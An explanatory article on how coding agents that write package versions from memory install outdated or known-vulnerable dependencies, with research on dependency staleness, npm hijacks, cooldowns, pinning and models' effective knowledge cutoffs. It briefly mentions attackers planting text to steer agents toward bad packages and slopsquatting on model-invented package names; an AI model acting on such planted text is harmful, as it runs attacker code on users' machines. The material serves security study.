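# Outdated training knowledge and unsafe dependency choices by coding agents

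## What does a model's knowledge cutoff have to do with the packages an agent installs?

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read and edit files, run commands and revise its work until a task is done. Most of what it builds depends on packages, which are pieces of software that other people have published for reuse. Packages change every day, but the model's training data contains little or nothing from after a date called the knowledge cutoff. When an agent writes a package's name, version number or function calls from memory, those details may be outdated, and it may install a release with a security flaw that the package's maintainers fixed months or years ago.

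### Packages, manifests and pins

Most programmers use a package to fetch a web page or read a spreadsheet rather than write their own code for it. The package becomes a dependency of their project, and it usually has dependencies of its own, called transitive dependencies. Packages come from registries, which are public download services such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary*, any Python developer can publish packages on PyPI as well as download them. Every project on PyPI has a unique name and one or more releases, each with a version number. A package's name on the registry need not match the name used in code. For example, Python programmers import the image library pillow by writing `import PIL`.

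A project lists its dependencies in a manifest, such as `requirements.txt` in Python or `package.json` in JavaScript. With the entry `requests`, the installer normally fetches the newest release of the package requests. The entry `requests>=2.31.0` is a range, which allows release 2.31.0 or any later one. The entry `requests==2.31.0` is a pin, which allows only release 2.31.0. *Repeatable Installs*, a page in the manual for pip, Python's standard installer, recommends pinning to protect against bugs and incompatibilities in new releases. But a pin also blocks fixes in later releases until someone changes it.

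Many projects also keep a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package in the tree, including transitive ones. According to npm's documentation, *package-lock.json* lets colleagues and servers that install the project later get an identical tree, even if the registry has newer versions by then. Python has a newer format of this kind, `pylock.toml`, which the tutorial site Real Python describes as a record of resolved dependencies that every tool can understand. If the first install chose an old version of a package, everyone who installs from the lockfile gets that version too.

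### How a flaw gets a number and a fix

Someone, often an outside researcher, finds a flaw and ideally tells the maintainers in private, and the maintainers prepare a fixed release. The flaw receives a CVE identifier, which is its number in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Databases such as OSV (for open-source software) and the US government's NVD list the affected versions and the release that fixes the flaw. Most records also include a severity score from 0 to 10. All this can happen within a day. The maintainers of requests published version 2.33.0, with a security fix, on 25 March 2026, and the change history in NVD's *CVE-2026-25645* (2026) shows that NVD received the record from GitHub, the code-hosting company, on the same date.

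Publication does nothing to the old release. It normally stays in the registry, and anyone who asks for it by number gets it.

### Why a model is behind on the day it comes out

Companies release a model some time after its training data ends. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, tested ten models on the Python versions they choose, and listed each model's release date beside its cutoff. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026 with a cutoff of August 2025, a gap of about seven months. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the gap was 13 months. For several of the open models, the only source for the cutoff is the model's own output when asked, so those dates are uncertain. The time since the cutoff keeps growing for as long as people use the model.

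The stated cutoff is the latest date from which the model could know something. Its knowledge of a particular subject may stop much earlier, and that earlier date is the effective cutoff.

This matters mainly because an agent acts on the model's output. A chatbot's user has to copy the code, install the package and run the result, which gives them a chance to check the version number, though Wang and colleagues point out that developers who accept generated code often don't realise that a version has been chosen. With an agent, that chance mostly disappears, because the harness (the program around the model) carries out whatever tool calls the model produces. One call writes the manifest, the next runs the installer, and another runs the tests.

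*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026), a KTH Royal Institute of Technology study of coding agents, describes the timing problem that arises when an agent installs an outdated package. Many projects rely on bots such as Dependabot and Renovate to find outdated dependencies and propose updates, but these bots check a dependency only after a developer has pushed the code to the shared repository. An agent writes an old version into the manifest and immediately builds and runs the code with it, so the old package has already run on the developer's machine before any bot checks it. Some projects also have a cooldown, a rule that delays the use of new releases, which keeps the old version in place for some days longer.

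### One script, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent for a Python script that checks a list of web addresses and reports the dead links. The agent chooses requests, the usual Python package for fetching things over the web. The *requests* page on the package index ecosyste.ms showed about 1.48 billion downloads in one month in spring 2026, and 32,025 other packages that depend on it.

The agent creates `requirements.txt` and writes `requests==2.31.0` from its training data, without looking up the version. This version is a likely choice, since 75% of the version labels for requests in Wang and colleagues' experiment were 2.31.0. The agent then runs the installer, which successfully installs the package from PyPI. The agent writes a small test, which passes because fetching a page works much the same in 2.31.0 as in the newest release. It then tells the user that the script is ready.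 No step has produced an error or a security warning.

Version 2.31.0 of Requests was once the right choice. *Requests Documentation* (Reitz, 2026) dates it to 22 May 2023 and describes it as a security release. Earlier versions, going back to 2.3.0 according to OSV's *PYSEC-2023-74*, could send a user's proxy password to the destination server. The maintainers strongly encouraged anyone who kept such a password in the proxy's address to upgrade to 2.31.0 or later. Much of the advice written in 2023 would have correctly recommended that version.

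Three more flaws have since been disclosed, and version 2.31.0 contains all of them: OSV's *CVE-2024-35195* (2024), *CVE-2024-47081* (2025) and *CVE-2026-25645* (2026).

| Record | Published | Fixed in | Severity | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-35195 | 20 May 2024 | 2.32.0 | 5.6 (medium) | If the first request in a session switches off the check of a server's certificate, later requests to that server skip it too, even when the program asks for it |
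| CVE-2024-47081 | 9 June 2025 | 2.32.4 | 5.3 (medium) | A specially built web address can make requests send login details from the user's `.netrc` file to a third party |
| CVE-2026-25645 | 25 March 2026 | 2.33.0 | 4.4 (medium) | One helper function unpacks files to a predictable place, where another user of the same machine can plant a malicious file |

The first flaw affects the link checker only if the script turns certificate checks off. The second is the most likely to matter. If the list of addresses comes from strangers and the machine has a `.netrc` file with passwords in it, a malicious address on the list could expose some of them. The third does not affect the link checker, because only programs that call the helper function directly are at risk. So the installed package is old and public records list it as vulnerable, but whether an attacker could exploit it depends on the script,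 the machine and the list.

Based on the dates in the table, Gemini 3.1 Pro's training data, which ends in January 2025, could cover the first flaw but not the other two. GPT-5.4's could cover the first two. Either model would have to look up the third. But the first fix came out before the cutoffs of nine of the ten models that Wang and colleagues tested, so a model's cutoff usually doesn't explain why it writes 2.31.0.

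Wang and colleagues describe a more serious case than Requests, in which a model specifies version 41.0.3 of the cryptography package. That version also installs without errors, but it has seven known CVEs.

Some current agents would get the link checker example right. In the trials by Sharma and colleagues, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote no outdated entries for the Python packages under test, because they let a packaging tool fill in the newest version or wrote an open version range. The same two agents wrote an outdated version every time in GitHub Actions, a build automation system that has no such tool.

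### Four different failures

A stale version is a release older than the newest stable one in the registry. By Sharma and colleagues' definition, `requests==2.31.0` is stale when the newest release is 2.34.2, but `requests>=2.31.0` is not, because it allows the newest. An installer can still install an old release from an open range, for instance when a lockfile holds it back. Staleness by itself may be harmless. Version 2.33.1 of requests is behind, but it has the fixes for all three flaws in the table, and the Linux distribution Debian listed no newer flaws in its security tracker in early December 2026. An old version can also be a deliberate and reasonable choice. Both agents in the KTH study usually chose an old release of the Kotlin language when the project had to run on Java 7.

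A known-vulnerable version is a release that already had a public vulnerability record when it was chosen. A developer who picked requests 2.31.0 in June 2023 therefore did nothing wrong, but an agent that picks it today is choosing a known-vulnerable version. Version numbers don't always show whether a package is vulnerable. Debian's current stable edition ships requests 2.32.3, and although the upstream release has the `.netrc` flaw, Debian's package fixes it under the same version number. That package still lacks the fix for the 2026 flaw.

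Outdated function calls are a separate problem because they can occur even with the newest package installed. In Requests, for example, the maintainers withdrew 2.32.0, the first release with the certificate fix, because of conflicts with the fix, according to PyPI's *Requests* page. Version 2.32.2 then introduced a new function, `get_connection_with_tls_context`, and deprecated the old `get_connection`. The maintainers also urged anyone with custom code in that area to check it for the same certificate problem. A model trained on years of older code may keep writing `get_connection`, and specifying a newer version in the manifest won't correct that.

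The last failure is choosing a package that does not exist, such as `numpyfast`, a made-up name that Sharma and colleagues use. Usually the installer reports an error and the agent tries something else, as it does when it invents a version number for a real package (Wang and colleagues repeatedly saw `opencv-python==4.8.0`, where the real releases have a fourth number). An invented name is more dangerous than an invented number because PyPI lets anyone register an unused name. An attacker who guesses which names models tend to invent can put malicious code there, a practice known as slopsquatting. This failure has the weakest link to the knowledge cutoff, because a name that never existed was not correct at any earlier date.

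### Why these count as unsafe actions

The agent in the example was trying to do what the user asked. Sharma and colleagues contrast cases like this, where an agent picks an outdated version without any attacker involved, with attacks in which someone plants text to steer an agent towards a bad package. Calling an honest mistake unsafe may seem harsh, particularly when it involves three medium-severity flaws.

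The argument for calling this "unsafe" is based on what the agent does, regardless of its intent. It downloads other people's code and runs it with the user's permissions, on a machine that may hold passwords and private files. The user wanted a link checker and would presumably have turned down a version with published flaws if anyone had mentioned them. The agent's tests don't reveal those flaws, because they check whether the script finds dead links. Choosing an old release is less of a problem when the agent states its reason, as with Kotlin on Java 7, because the user can disagree.

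Human developers also keep outdated dependencies. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work by Kula and colleagues that found them in 81.5% of the software systems studied. Most of those dependencies became outdated after someone chose them, whereas the agent adds one that is already old. People also differ in which dependencies they neglect, but a model that favours one release of the requests package puts the same three flaws into every project where it pins that release.

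## Is an old version of a package more dangerous than a new one?

Researchers keep finding flaws in old releases, and maintainers usually put the fixes in newer ones, so a project that stays on an old release accumulates published flaws. New releases are dangerous for a different reason. Hardly anyone has examined them in the first hours after publication, and attackers have used those hours to distribute malicious code. Most of the research on both dangers concerns projects run by people, so it gives a rough idea of the harm an agent could cause by choosing an outdated release or by always choosing the newest one.

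### How to measure staleness

*Measuring Dependency Freshness in Software Systems* (Cox, Bouwers and colleagues, 2015) defines dependency freshness as the difference between the version a project uses and the version it would ideally use, which the paper takes to be the newest release. If a package has had releases 1.2.0, 1.2.1, 1.3.0 and 1.3.1, in that order, a project using 1.2.0 is three releases behind. The gap can also be measured in days. Version 2.31.0 of requests, the one in the link checker, came out on 22 May 2023, 1,038 days before version 2.33.0 on 25 March 2026.

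Some developers measure how outdated a project is in libyears, the combined age of its dependencies in years. In the example on PyPI, a system with one dependency a year old and another three years old is four libyears out of date. The software firm Singlebrook tries to keep its clients' applications below 10 libyears and regularly rescues projects that are more than 100 behind.

Measuring how outdated a dependency is in days can give a very different result from measuring it in releases. Version 1.1.1 of the Java package commons-logging came out in November 2007 and its successor in March 2013, so a project could fall more than five years behind by missing a single release. By contrast, the client package of the Jetty web server had 128 releases in under five years. Cox and colleagues counted releases because they preferred to be lenient towards mature packages that rarely change.

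Later researchers call this gap technical lag. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges* (2024) separates version lag, the number of releases a dependency is behind, from security lag, which exists only when a newer release fixes a known vulnerability in the version in use. *How Quickly Do Development Teams Update Their Vulnerable Dependencies?* (2024) makes a similar distinction in terms of time. Suppose a project keeps one release for 400 days. A newer release appears on day 100, and another on day 300 fixes a published flaw. The dependency is out of date for 300 days, but a fix for the flaw is available and unused for only 100 of them.

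### Outdated systems and vulnerable dependencies

Cox and colleagues examined 75 Java systems belonging to 30 clients of the Software Improvement Group, an Amsterdam firm that assesses software. Only 16.7% of the dependencies were on the newest release, and 64.1% were more than a year behind. They rated each system from one to five stars based on the share of its dependencies that were 10, 16 or 22 releases behind. They then checked which systems had a dependency with a published CVE, and got usable results for 71 systems.

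| Freshness rating | Systems | Systems with a known-vulnerable dependency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 stars (freshest) | 3 | 1 |
| 4 stars | 14 | 3 |
| 3 stars | 22 | 4 |
| 2 stars | 26 | 15 |
| 1 star | 6 | 2 |

Of the 32 systems with one or two stars, 17 (53%) had a vulnerable dependency, compared with 8 of the 39 fresher systems (21%). The paper's best-known claim is that systems with outdated dependencies are four times as likely to have security issues, but that figure is an odds ratio. The odds were 17 to 15 in the outdated group and 8 to 31 in the fresher one, a ratio of a little over four. When an outcome is this common, an odds ratio makes the difference look larger than most readers would expect. Dividing the two percentages shows that the outdated systems were about 2.6 times as likely to have a vulnerable dependency.

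Sharma and colleagues cite the fourfold figure as evidence that stale dependencies are a security risk, so its limits matter for agents too. Cox and colleagues compared systems at a single point in time and did not claim causation. The systems differed in many ways besides freshness. A system with more dependencies has more chances of including a vulnerable one, and a team that neglects updates may neglect other things. Cox and colleagues also set the cutoff between two and three stars after looking at the counts, which tends to enlarge a difference, and a finer comparison by number of vulnerable dependencies was not statistically significant.

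People have had years to find flaws in a release from 2008 but only weeks to find them in one from last month, so some of the more up-to-date systems probably contained flaws that nobody had reported yet. The study therefore measures only *known* vulnerabilities and can't show how much updating would reduce a system's total number of flaws.

This uncertainty doesn't affect whether an upgrade fixes a particular flaw. Moving requests from 2.31.0 to 2.33.0 removes all three published flaws described earlier. The correlation is a weaker guide to how much safer newer dependencies make an average project.

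### How far behind people usually are

*Do Developers Update Their Library Dependencies?* (Kula, German and colleagues, 2017) reconstructed 852,322 dependency changes from the histories of 4,659 Java projects on GitHub. For each of 2,736 library versions, excluding the newest version of each library, the study compared the number of systems using it at its peak with the number still using it when the data ended in 2015. On average, the final number was 81.5% of the peak.

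According to the paper's abstract, 81.5% of systems keep outdated dependencies, and *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges* repeats this claim. But the figure is an average over library versions, so the share of systems with at least one outdated dependency could be higher or lower. The data do show that users are slow to leave a popular version. Version 1.2.15 of the logging library log4j had kept 98% of its peak users, although its maintainers had released successors in 2010 and 2012.

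Kula and colleagues also wrote to developers whose projects still used a version with a serious published flaw. Only 16 replied. Eleven of them (69%) had not known about the flaw, and they promptly moved off the vulnerable version once they learned of it. Other reasons for not updating included the effort involved and doubts about whose job it was. The survey is tiny, but it suggests that some developers neglected updates because they didn't know about the flaw, and that a timely warning would have prompted them to act.

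More recent numbers come from *State of DevSecOps* (2026), a report on tens of thousands of applications by Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software. The median dependency was 278 days behind its latest major version, up from 215 days a year earlier. (The major version is the first part of a version number, such as the 2 in 2.31.0.) Among the languages Datadog names, Java had the highest median, at 492 days. Services deployed daily were 172 days behind, compared with 295 days for those deployed less than once a month.

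Datadog also found that library versions from 2025 had 1.3 vulnerabilities on average, those from 2024 had 1.9, and those from 2023 had 3.8. This increase with age fits the results of Cox and colleagues. But Datadog attributes much of the jump for 2023 to six CVEs in Spring, a widely used family of Java packages, so an extra year of age doesn't usually double the count.

### Why a vulnerable dependency may be harmless

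Whether an attacker can use a published flaw in a package depends on the program around it. The program may never call the faulty function, as with the link checker and the helper function that unpacks files. It may call the function but only with data that its own developers wrote. The flaw may require a setting that the program leaves off, or the program may run on an internal machine that outsiders can't reach. Developers also use some packages only for testing and building, and these never become part of the running product.

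He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, point to earlier research in which many vulnerabilities proved hard to exploit and developers came to treat warnings about them as false alarms. Datadog tried to put a number on this. It took the vulnerabilities with a "critical" base score and recalculated each score with four pieces of context:

- whether the service was in production
- whether it was open to the internet
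- whether a public exploit existed
- how likely exploitation was, according to a forecasting system called EPSS

Only 18% of the flaws rated "critical" kept that rating. The share that did was 49% for PHP packages and 2% for .NET packages. These are estimates from general signals, because Datadog did not attack any of the services. A flaw that drops from "critical" to "high" may still deserve a prompt fix.

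In the same report, Datadog found at least one "exploitable vulnerability" in 87% of organizations. It counted a vulnerability as exploitable if it appeared in public catalogues of flaws that attackers have used or that have published exploits. A flaw from these catalogues may not be exploitable in a particular service that contains it.

Attackers exploit only a small share of the vulnerabilities that researchers find across all software, so a given CVE is unlikely to be exploited. But the number of CVEs keeps growing, and each new one can add a known vulnerability to an old release, including one that had none when a model learned to recommend it.

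A flaw that attackers can't reach now may also become reachable later, if someone opens an internal tool to the public or an agent adds a feature that calls the faulty function. When an update is small and compatible, installing it is often less work than proving that the program doesn't need it.

### When the newest release is the dangerous one

In September 2025 an attacker tricked one npm maintainer into giving up login details, then published altered versions of chalk (which colours terminal text), debug (which prints diagnostic messages) and about a dozen other packages. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, the packages together have more than 2 billion downloads a week. The added code rewrote cryptocurrency wallet addresses inside any browser application that loaded it, presumably to redirect payments. The altered versions were available for about two hours before the community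 noticed them and npm took them down.

A similar attack hit axios, a JavaScript package that does roughly the same job as requests, on 31 March 2026. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) reports that the malicious versions came from a compromised npm account and added a dependency that installed a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control the computer from elsewhere. GitHub reports that npm removed these versions within hours too. By August, Amazon was blaming a North Korean hacker group for a surge in attacks on open-source packages, according to *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026).

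A hijacked release can do damage as soon as someone installs it, whereas an ordinary vulnerability is an accident, and an attacker still has to find a program where it can be used. During the first hours, no vulnerability database lists the hijacked release, and a tool that checks only whether a version is the newest would approve it. On that day in March, a project pinned to an old version of axios was safer than one that fetched the latest release.

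The risks of old and new versions are hard to compare. GitHub published more than 6,500 advisories about malicious npm packages in the year to May 2026, but that total isn't limited to hijacked releases of popular packages. In Datadog's data, 1.6% of organizations using npm had used at least one malicious dependency during 2025, far below the 87% with an "exploitable" flaw. But the 1.6% had run an attacker's code, whereas many of the 87% may never be attacked through the flaw.

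Many organizations face risks from both old and new versions. Half of those in Datadog's data used at least one library within a day of its release, while the median dependency was nine months behind. Avoiding new releases does not fully protect them, since a model in a test by the security company Sonatype recommended harmful releases.

### Waiting a few days

Hijacks of popular packages tend to be short, so a simple defence is a cooldown, which delays installing each new release until other people have tried it. The update bot Renovate introduced a waiting period in 2019, before the recent attacks, because npm lets authors withdraw a package within 72 hours, which could break the builds of projects that had updated at once. GitHub added cooldowns to its own bot, Dependabot, in July 2025 as a security feature. Since July 2026, Dependabot has waited three days unless a project chooses otherwise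 (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026).

GitHub bases the three-day cooldown on a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026. In several of the best-known cases, the malicious version disappeared within hours, and GitHub concludes that a cooldown could have filtered out most of these short-lived releases. This is reasonable evidence, though widely reported incidents may not be typical. A 2020 study cited by He et al. found that malicious packages stayed available for 209 days on average. Malicious releases are probably detected much faster in popular packages than in obscure ones, and if so, a cooldown gives little protection for the obscure ones.

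GitHub itself lists attacks that a cooldown would miss, such as a backdoor that lies dormant for months, sabotage by a maintainer and a compromised build system. Waiting also helps only if someone finds the attack in the meantime. If every project waited three days, fewer people would install a malicious release early and notice something odd, so detection would depend more on automated scanners and security researchers.

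Sharma and colleagues object that cooldowns lengthen the time a project spends on stale versions. Dependabot partly addresses this by proposing security fixes immediately, but GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* notes that a project gets these immediate fixes only if it has switched on Dependabot's security updates. If maintainers release a fix before anyone publishes an advisory for the flaw, Dependabot delays it like any ordinary update. For most projects the added delay still looks small, since three or even seven days is very little beside a median lag of 278 days.

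Few projects had chosen to wait before the default changed. Tanaka and colleagues started from the 10,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars and found 1,462 active ones with a working Dependabot configuration. Between July 2025 and April 2026, 135 of them (9%) adopted a cooldown. Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases where the researchers could identify one, often because a tool that scans configuration files had raised a warning. Most adopters set one general delay and did not change it later, and seven days was by far the most common choice. A few exempted packages that need urgent fixes, such as cryptographic libraries.

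No repository abandoned cooldowns entirely. Adoption rose fastest in March and April 2026, around the time of the axios attack, but the researchers could not tell whether the attack caused the increase. They did not measure whether any cooldown had stopped an attack, and they say seven days is a common choice that has not been proven optimal.

Dependabot's cooldown delays only the updates that Dependabot proposes, so it doesn't protect a coding agent that runs an installer directly. The agent gets the newest release unless someone has also set a delay in the package manager, which npm, pnpm, Yarn, Bun and uv now allow.

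An agent that writes a version number from memory accidentally applies a very long cooldown, because it can't name a release that came out after its training data ended. But if a few days are enough to avoid most hijacks, the remaining months add little safety and allow more published flaws to build up. Choosing the newest release that has been public for several days and has no known flaw would give most of the benefit without the long delay. The remembered version number also fixes the version of only the package the agent names, not of its dependencies.

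### Pins or ranges

The long dispute about pinning packages to exact versions centres on transitive dependencies. Under npm's conventions, the first part of a version number goes up when a release breaks existing code, the second when it adds features, and the third when it only fixes bugs. A manifest can therefore contain a range such as `^1.2.0`, which admits every release from 1.2.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. Developers call this floating. It brings in fixes without any work, but it also brings in malicious updates, which attackers often disguise as bug fixes. Pinning the package to 1.2.0 keeps out both the fixes and the malicious updates.

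Many security specialists recommend pinning dependencies for that reason. OpenSSF Scorecard, which grades the security of open-source projects, includes pinned dependencies among its 18 good practices. He and colleagues tested the advice by simulation on 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub repositories. They rebuilt each project's dependency tree as it would have been on five dates between September 2022 and September 2023, once with the project's real manifest and once with every direct dependency pinned. They assumed nobody updated the pins by hand during the year.

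| Average per project | Real manifest | All direct dependencies pinned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 | +47% |
| Known-vulnerable dependencies | 2.13 | 2.70 | +27% |
| Packages present in several versions | 22.38 | 23.51 | +5% |
| Automatic updates since the start | 30.30 | 24.86 | −18% |
| Dependencies with an open range | 432.35 | 427.83 | −1% |

The last row matters most for hijacks because a malicious update could enter automatically through any open range. Pinning barely reduced the number of open ranges. A typical GitHub repository in the sample had 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones, and the project's own manifest can't control the transitive ranges.

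Pinning made things worse in large projects by increasing the number of open ranges. In a regression model fitted by He and colleagues, pinning changes the natural logarithm of that number by roughly −0.519 + 0.084 × ln(*n*), where *n* is the number of packages in the dependency tree. This gives about 17% fewer open ranges for 50 packages and about 13% more for 2,000. The researchers calculated that the two terms cancel at 498 packages, and around a quarter of the GitHub repositories were above that size.

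Pinning can backfire in npm because of how npm settles version conflicts. Suppose a project uses packages A and B, and both need C. With open ranges, npm can usually find one version of C that suits both. If the project pins an old release of A that needs C 1, while B needs C 2, npm installs both versions of C. Each copy brings its own dependencies, with their own open ranges. Most other package managers allow only one version of each package, so He and colleagues expect pinning there to have little benefit against hijacks but not to backfire.

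Rahman, Marley and colleagues (2025), in *Which Is Better For Reducing Outdated and Vulnerable Dependencies*, widened the comparison to PyPI and Cargo, Rust's package manager. They used survival analysis, a statistical method, to estimate how long dependencies last before becoming outdated or vulnerable. Dependencies with version ranges that accept any later release, even a new major version, were the least likely to become outdated. Those with ranges like `^1.2.0`, which stop before the next major version, were the least likely to become vulnerable. These ranges were also the most common among vulnerable dependencies, but the two results are compatible if developers use them far more than any other kind.

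Older evidence supports the same conclusion. *On the evolution of technical lag in the npm package dependency network* (2018) presents a study of nearly 400 security reports. More than 40% of the releases that depended on a vulnerable package did not receive the fix automatically because their version constraints were too strict.

The research suggests that version ranges keep out known flaws better than pins do, and that pins protect less against hijacks than many specialists think. An application still need not install the newest versions every time. He and colleagues recommend that applications save a lockfile in the shared repository, because it also covers transitive dependencies. In their sample, 44% of GitHub repositories did this. The approach works only for finished applications, because packages meant for reuse can't pass their lockfiles on to the projects that install them.

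He and colleagues simulated pinning under unfavorable conditions. They left the pins untouched for a year, which a team that uses Dependabot would not do. They also pinned each dependency to the lowest version its range allowed, which was often already old, whereas a careful developer would start from a recent one. An agent that pins a version from memory is closer to the simulated case than to the careful developer.

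## Why does a model recall versions older than its own cutoff?

Tutorials, forum answers and manifests that mention a release build up over months and years, and most stay online after newer releases appear. The training data of a model with an August 2025 cutoff may therefore contain thousands of mentions of a 2023 release but only a handful for a July 2025 release. When a prompt calls for a version number, the model tends to write the one that appears most often in its training data.

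### Why the likeliest version is an old one

A language model writes text in small pieces and chooses each piece according to probabilities learned from its training data, without comparing release dates. After `requests==`, the number 2.31.0 gets a high probability if it often followed those characters in that data.

An old release can appear in training data more often than its replacement, even if every developer was up to date when writing. Suppose developers publish 100 pages a month that pin some package, always to its newest release. Release A is the newest for a year, and release B is the newest for the last two months before the training data ends. The training data then has 1,200 pages with A and 200 with B, so a model that always picked the most likely version number would write A every time. Kula and colleagues found that real developers are also slow to leave a popular version,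 so A would keep gaining mentions after B came out.

Version 2.31.0 of requests had a similar start, as the newest release for about a year, until May 2024.

For package versions, this explanation is a hypothesis. Wang and colleagues propose it because it fits their results, but they did not count version numbers in any model's training data, which most companies keep secret. Besides web pages, companies also train models on text that other models wrote, which could spread the same favoured versions. The most direct evidence for the hypothesis comes from research on Wikipedia.

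### How researchers measure an effective cutoff

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly copies, from April 2016 to April 2023, of 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia pages. They calculated each model's perplexity on the copies. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so it is low for text that closely resembles the training data. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

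The researchers chose models with open or well-described training data, so they could often check their results against it. Three older models, including Pythia, best fitted the Wikipedia of March 2020. This was correct, because their training data included a complete copy from that month. RedPajama, a newer family of models, best fitted the Wikipedia of mid-2019, even though its training data included a complete copy from March 2023. The researchers searched that data and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023.

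The old text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used in many training sets. A crawl from 2023 contains many pages that have not changed for years, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Cheng and colleagues found Wikipedia text even in a dataset whose makers had removed everything from wikipedia.org. Most developers try to delete duplicates from their training data, but their tools often miss copies with small differences.

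Two versions of Pythia provide something close to an experiment. The first was trained on data that contained the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, because the dataset's makers wanted to give Wikipedia extra weight. The second was trained on the same data without the duplicates, and its effective cutoff was earlier. So the number of copies of each version affected which version the model fitted best. Wang and colleagues suspect the same mechanism for packages.

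For *New York Times* articles, by contrast, the effective cutoffs matched the stated ones. A news article normally keeps its original text, so it has no older versions competing with the latest one, as a Wikipedia page does. Package releases probably resemble both. A release announcement is like a news article, while the version number after `requests==` is like a page with many past versions. If so, a model could answer correctly that a newer release exists and still write the old number in a manifest.

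### Effective cutoffs of newer models

Companies with closed models rarely let outsiders see the probabilities that a perplexity test needs, so later studies have used dated questions. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and identified the dates at which scores dropped. For xAI's Grok 4, the main drop came in November 2024, the month that xAI gives as the cutoff. For Meta's Llama 4 Scout, the last drop came in March 2024, five months before the stated cutoff. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B had a stated cutoff in mid-2024, but its scores dropped in September 2023.

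Some models' recall declines gradually in the months before their stated cutoff. Anthropic gives August 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Opus 4.5. On the leaderboard kept by Pęzik and colleagues, the model averaged 1.5 out of 2 on events from December 2024, 0.62 on those from February 2025 and zero on those from June 2025. A likely reason is that events shortly before a cutoff have had little time to gather follow-up coverage, just as a new release has few tutorials. But many models also decline to answer questions about recent events, which lowers their scores even if the training data covered those events.

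The newest measurements do not all show a model's knowledge ending before its official cutoff. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) contains 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. It defines a model's boundary as the first month in which accuracy falls to a low level and stays there. The boundary matched the official cutoff for Gemini 3.8 Flash (March 2026) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (June 2026). For GPT-6 Astra, it was June 2026, about two months later than OpenAI's official date.

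So an effective cutoff does not always fall before the stated one. However, this boundary marks the end of the decline in accuracy, which for Claude Haiku 5.5 began eight months earlier, in October 2025. The model's boundary also varied by subject, from March 2026 for overall market movements to August 2026 for economic and policy news. Neither study tested knowledge of package releases, for which the boundary may differ.

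### What PinTrace measured

Wang and colleagues built PinTrace, a set of 1,000 programming tasks, to find out which package versions models write. The tasks are Stack Overflow questions from 2020 to 2025, each with an accepted answer whose Python code uses at least one third-party package. The researchers kept only packages with at least one published vulnerability, and they sampled the questions so that a few popular packages such as pandas and numpy would not dominate. The final set covers 267 packages.

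Each of the ten models answered every question in two formats. One prompt asked for code and a `requirements.txt` manifest, and the other asked for a comment with a version number beside every import. The format strongly affected how often a model gave a version. GPT-5.4 gave one for 95% of package uses in the comment format but only 6% in the manifest format, where it mostly wrote bare package names. Qwen3-30B, a small model, showed the opposite pattern, with 27% in comments and 59% in manifests.

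The results on version age come from the comment format, so they measure what a model recalls when the prompt requires a version number. Many models leave the number out when it is optional, as the rates above show. The models also had no tools and gave one answer per question, and Wang and colleagues make no claims about agents.

The answers clustered on a few releases. Across all ten models, version 2.31.0 made up 75% of the version numbers given for requests, version 3.14.0 made up 73% of those for djangorestframework, a package for building web services, and version 1.24.3 made up 43% of those for numpy, the standard package for numerical work. At least nine of the ten models wrote requests 2.31.0, which is more agreement than a quirk of one company's training would produce.

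The median version each model wrote was well behind that model's cutoff. The gap ranged from nine months for Kimi-K2.5 to 31 months for Qwen3.5-397B, and several models fell between 14 and 17 months.

### How old the recalled versions are now

GPT-5.4 has a cutoff of August 2025 and a lag of about 16 months, so its median recalled release came out around April 2024. In December 2026, 16 months after the cutoff, that release is about 32 months old, and half of its age comes from the lag.

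Retraining on newer data reduces only the second half, the time since the cutoff, and never removes all of it. GPT-5.4 came out seven months after its cutoff, so its median recalled release was already about 23 months old on launch day. GPT-6 Astra has an official cutoff of April 2026. If it had the same 16-month lag (an assumption, since PinTrace predates it), its median recalled release would date from December 2024 and be 24 months old now, eight months less than GPT-5.4's.

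The same calculation for other models gives a surprising result:

| Model | Cutoff in PinTrace | Median recalled release | Lag in months | Age in December 2026, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | April 2024 | July 2023 | 9 | 41 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | about April 2024 | 16 | 32 |
| Qwen3-30B | December 2024 | May 2023 | 19 | 43 |
| Qwen3-235B | December 2024 | March 2023 | 21 | 45 |
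| Qwen3.5-397B | January 2026 | June 2023 | 31 | 42 |

Kimi-K2.5 has the shortest lag of the ten models, at nine months, and Qwen3.5-397B has the longest, at 31 months, yet their median recalled releases came out only a month apart. Almost all of the difference in lag comes from the models' cutoff dates. The versions they recall are about equally old for someone using them today.

The lag also includes packages with no release since 2023, whose latest versions are old but still current. Three quarters of the questions in PinTrace date from 2020 to 2022, so some may have made the models more likely to choose versions from that period.

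### Doubtful cutoff dates

The cutoffs at both extremes are doubtful. Wang and colleagues got the dates for six of the ten models, including Kimi-K2.5 and all three Qwen models in the table, by asking the models. Such answers are often wrong. When Pęzik and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-120B for its cutoff, it gave September 2021, two years before the date when its scores dropped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer was a year and a half too early.

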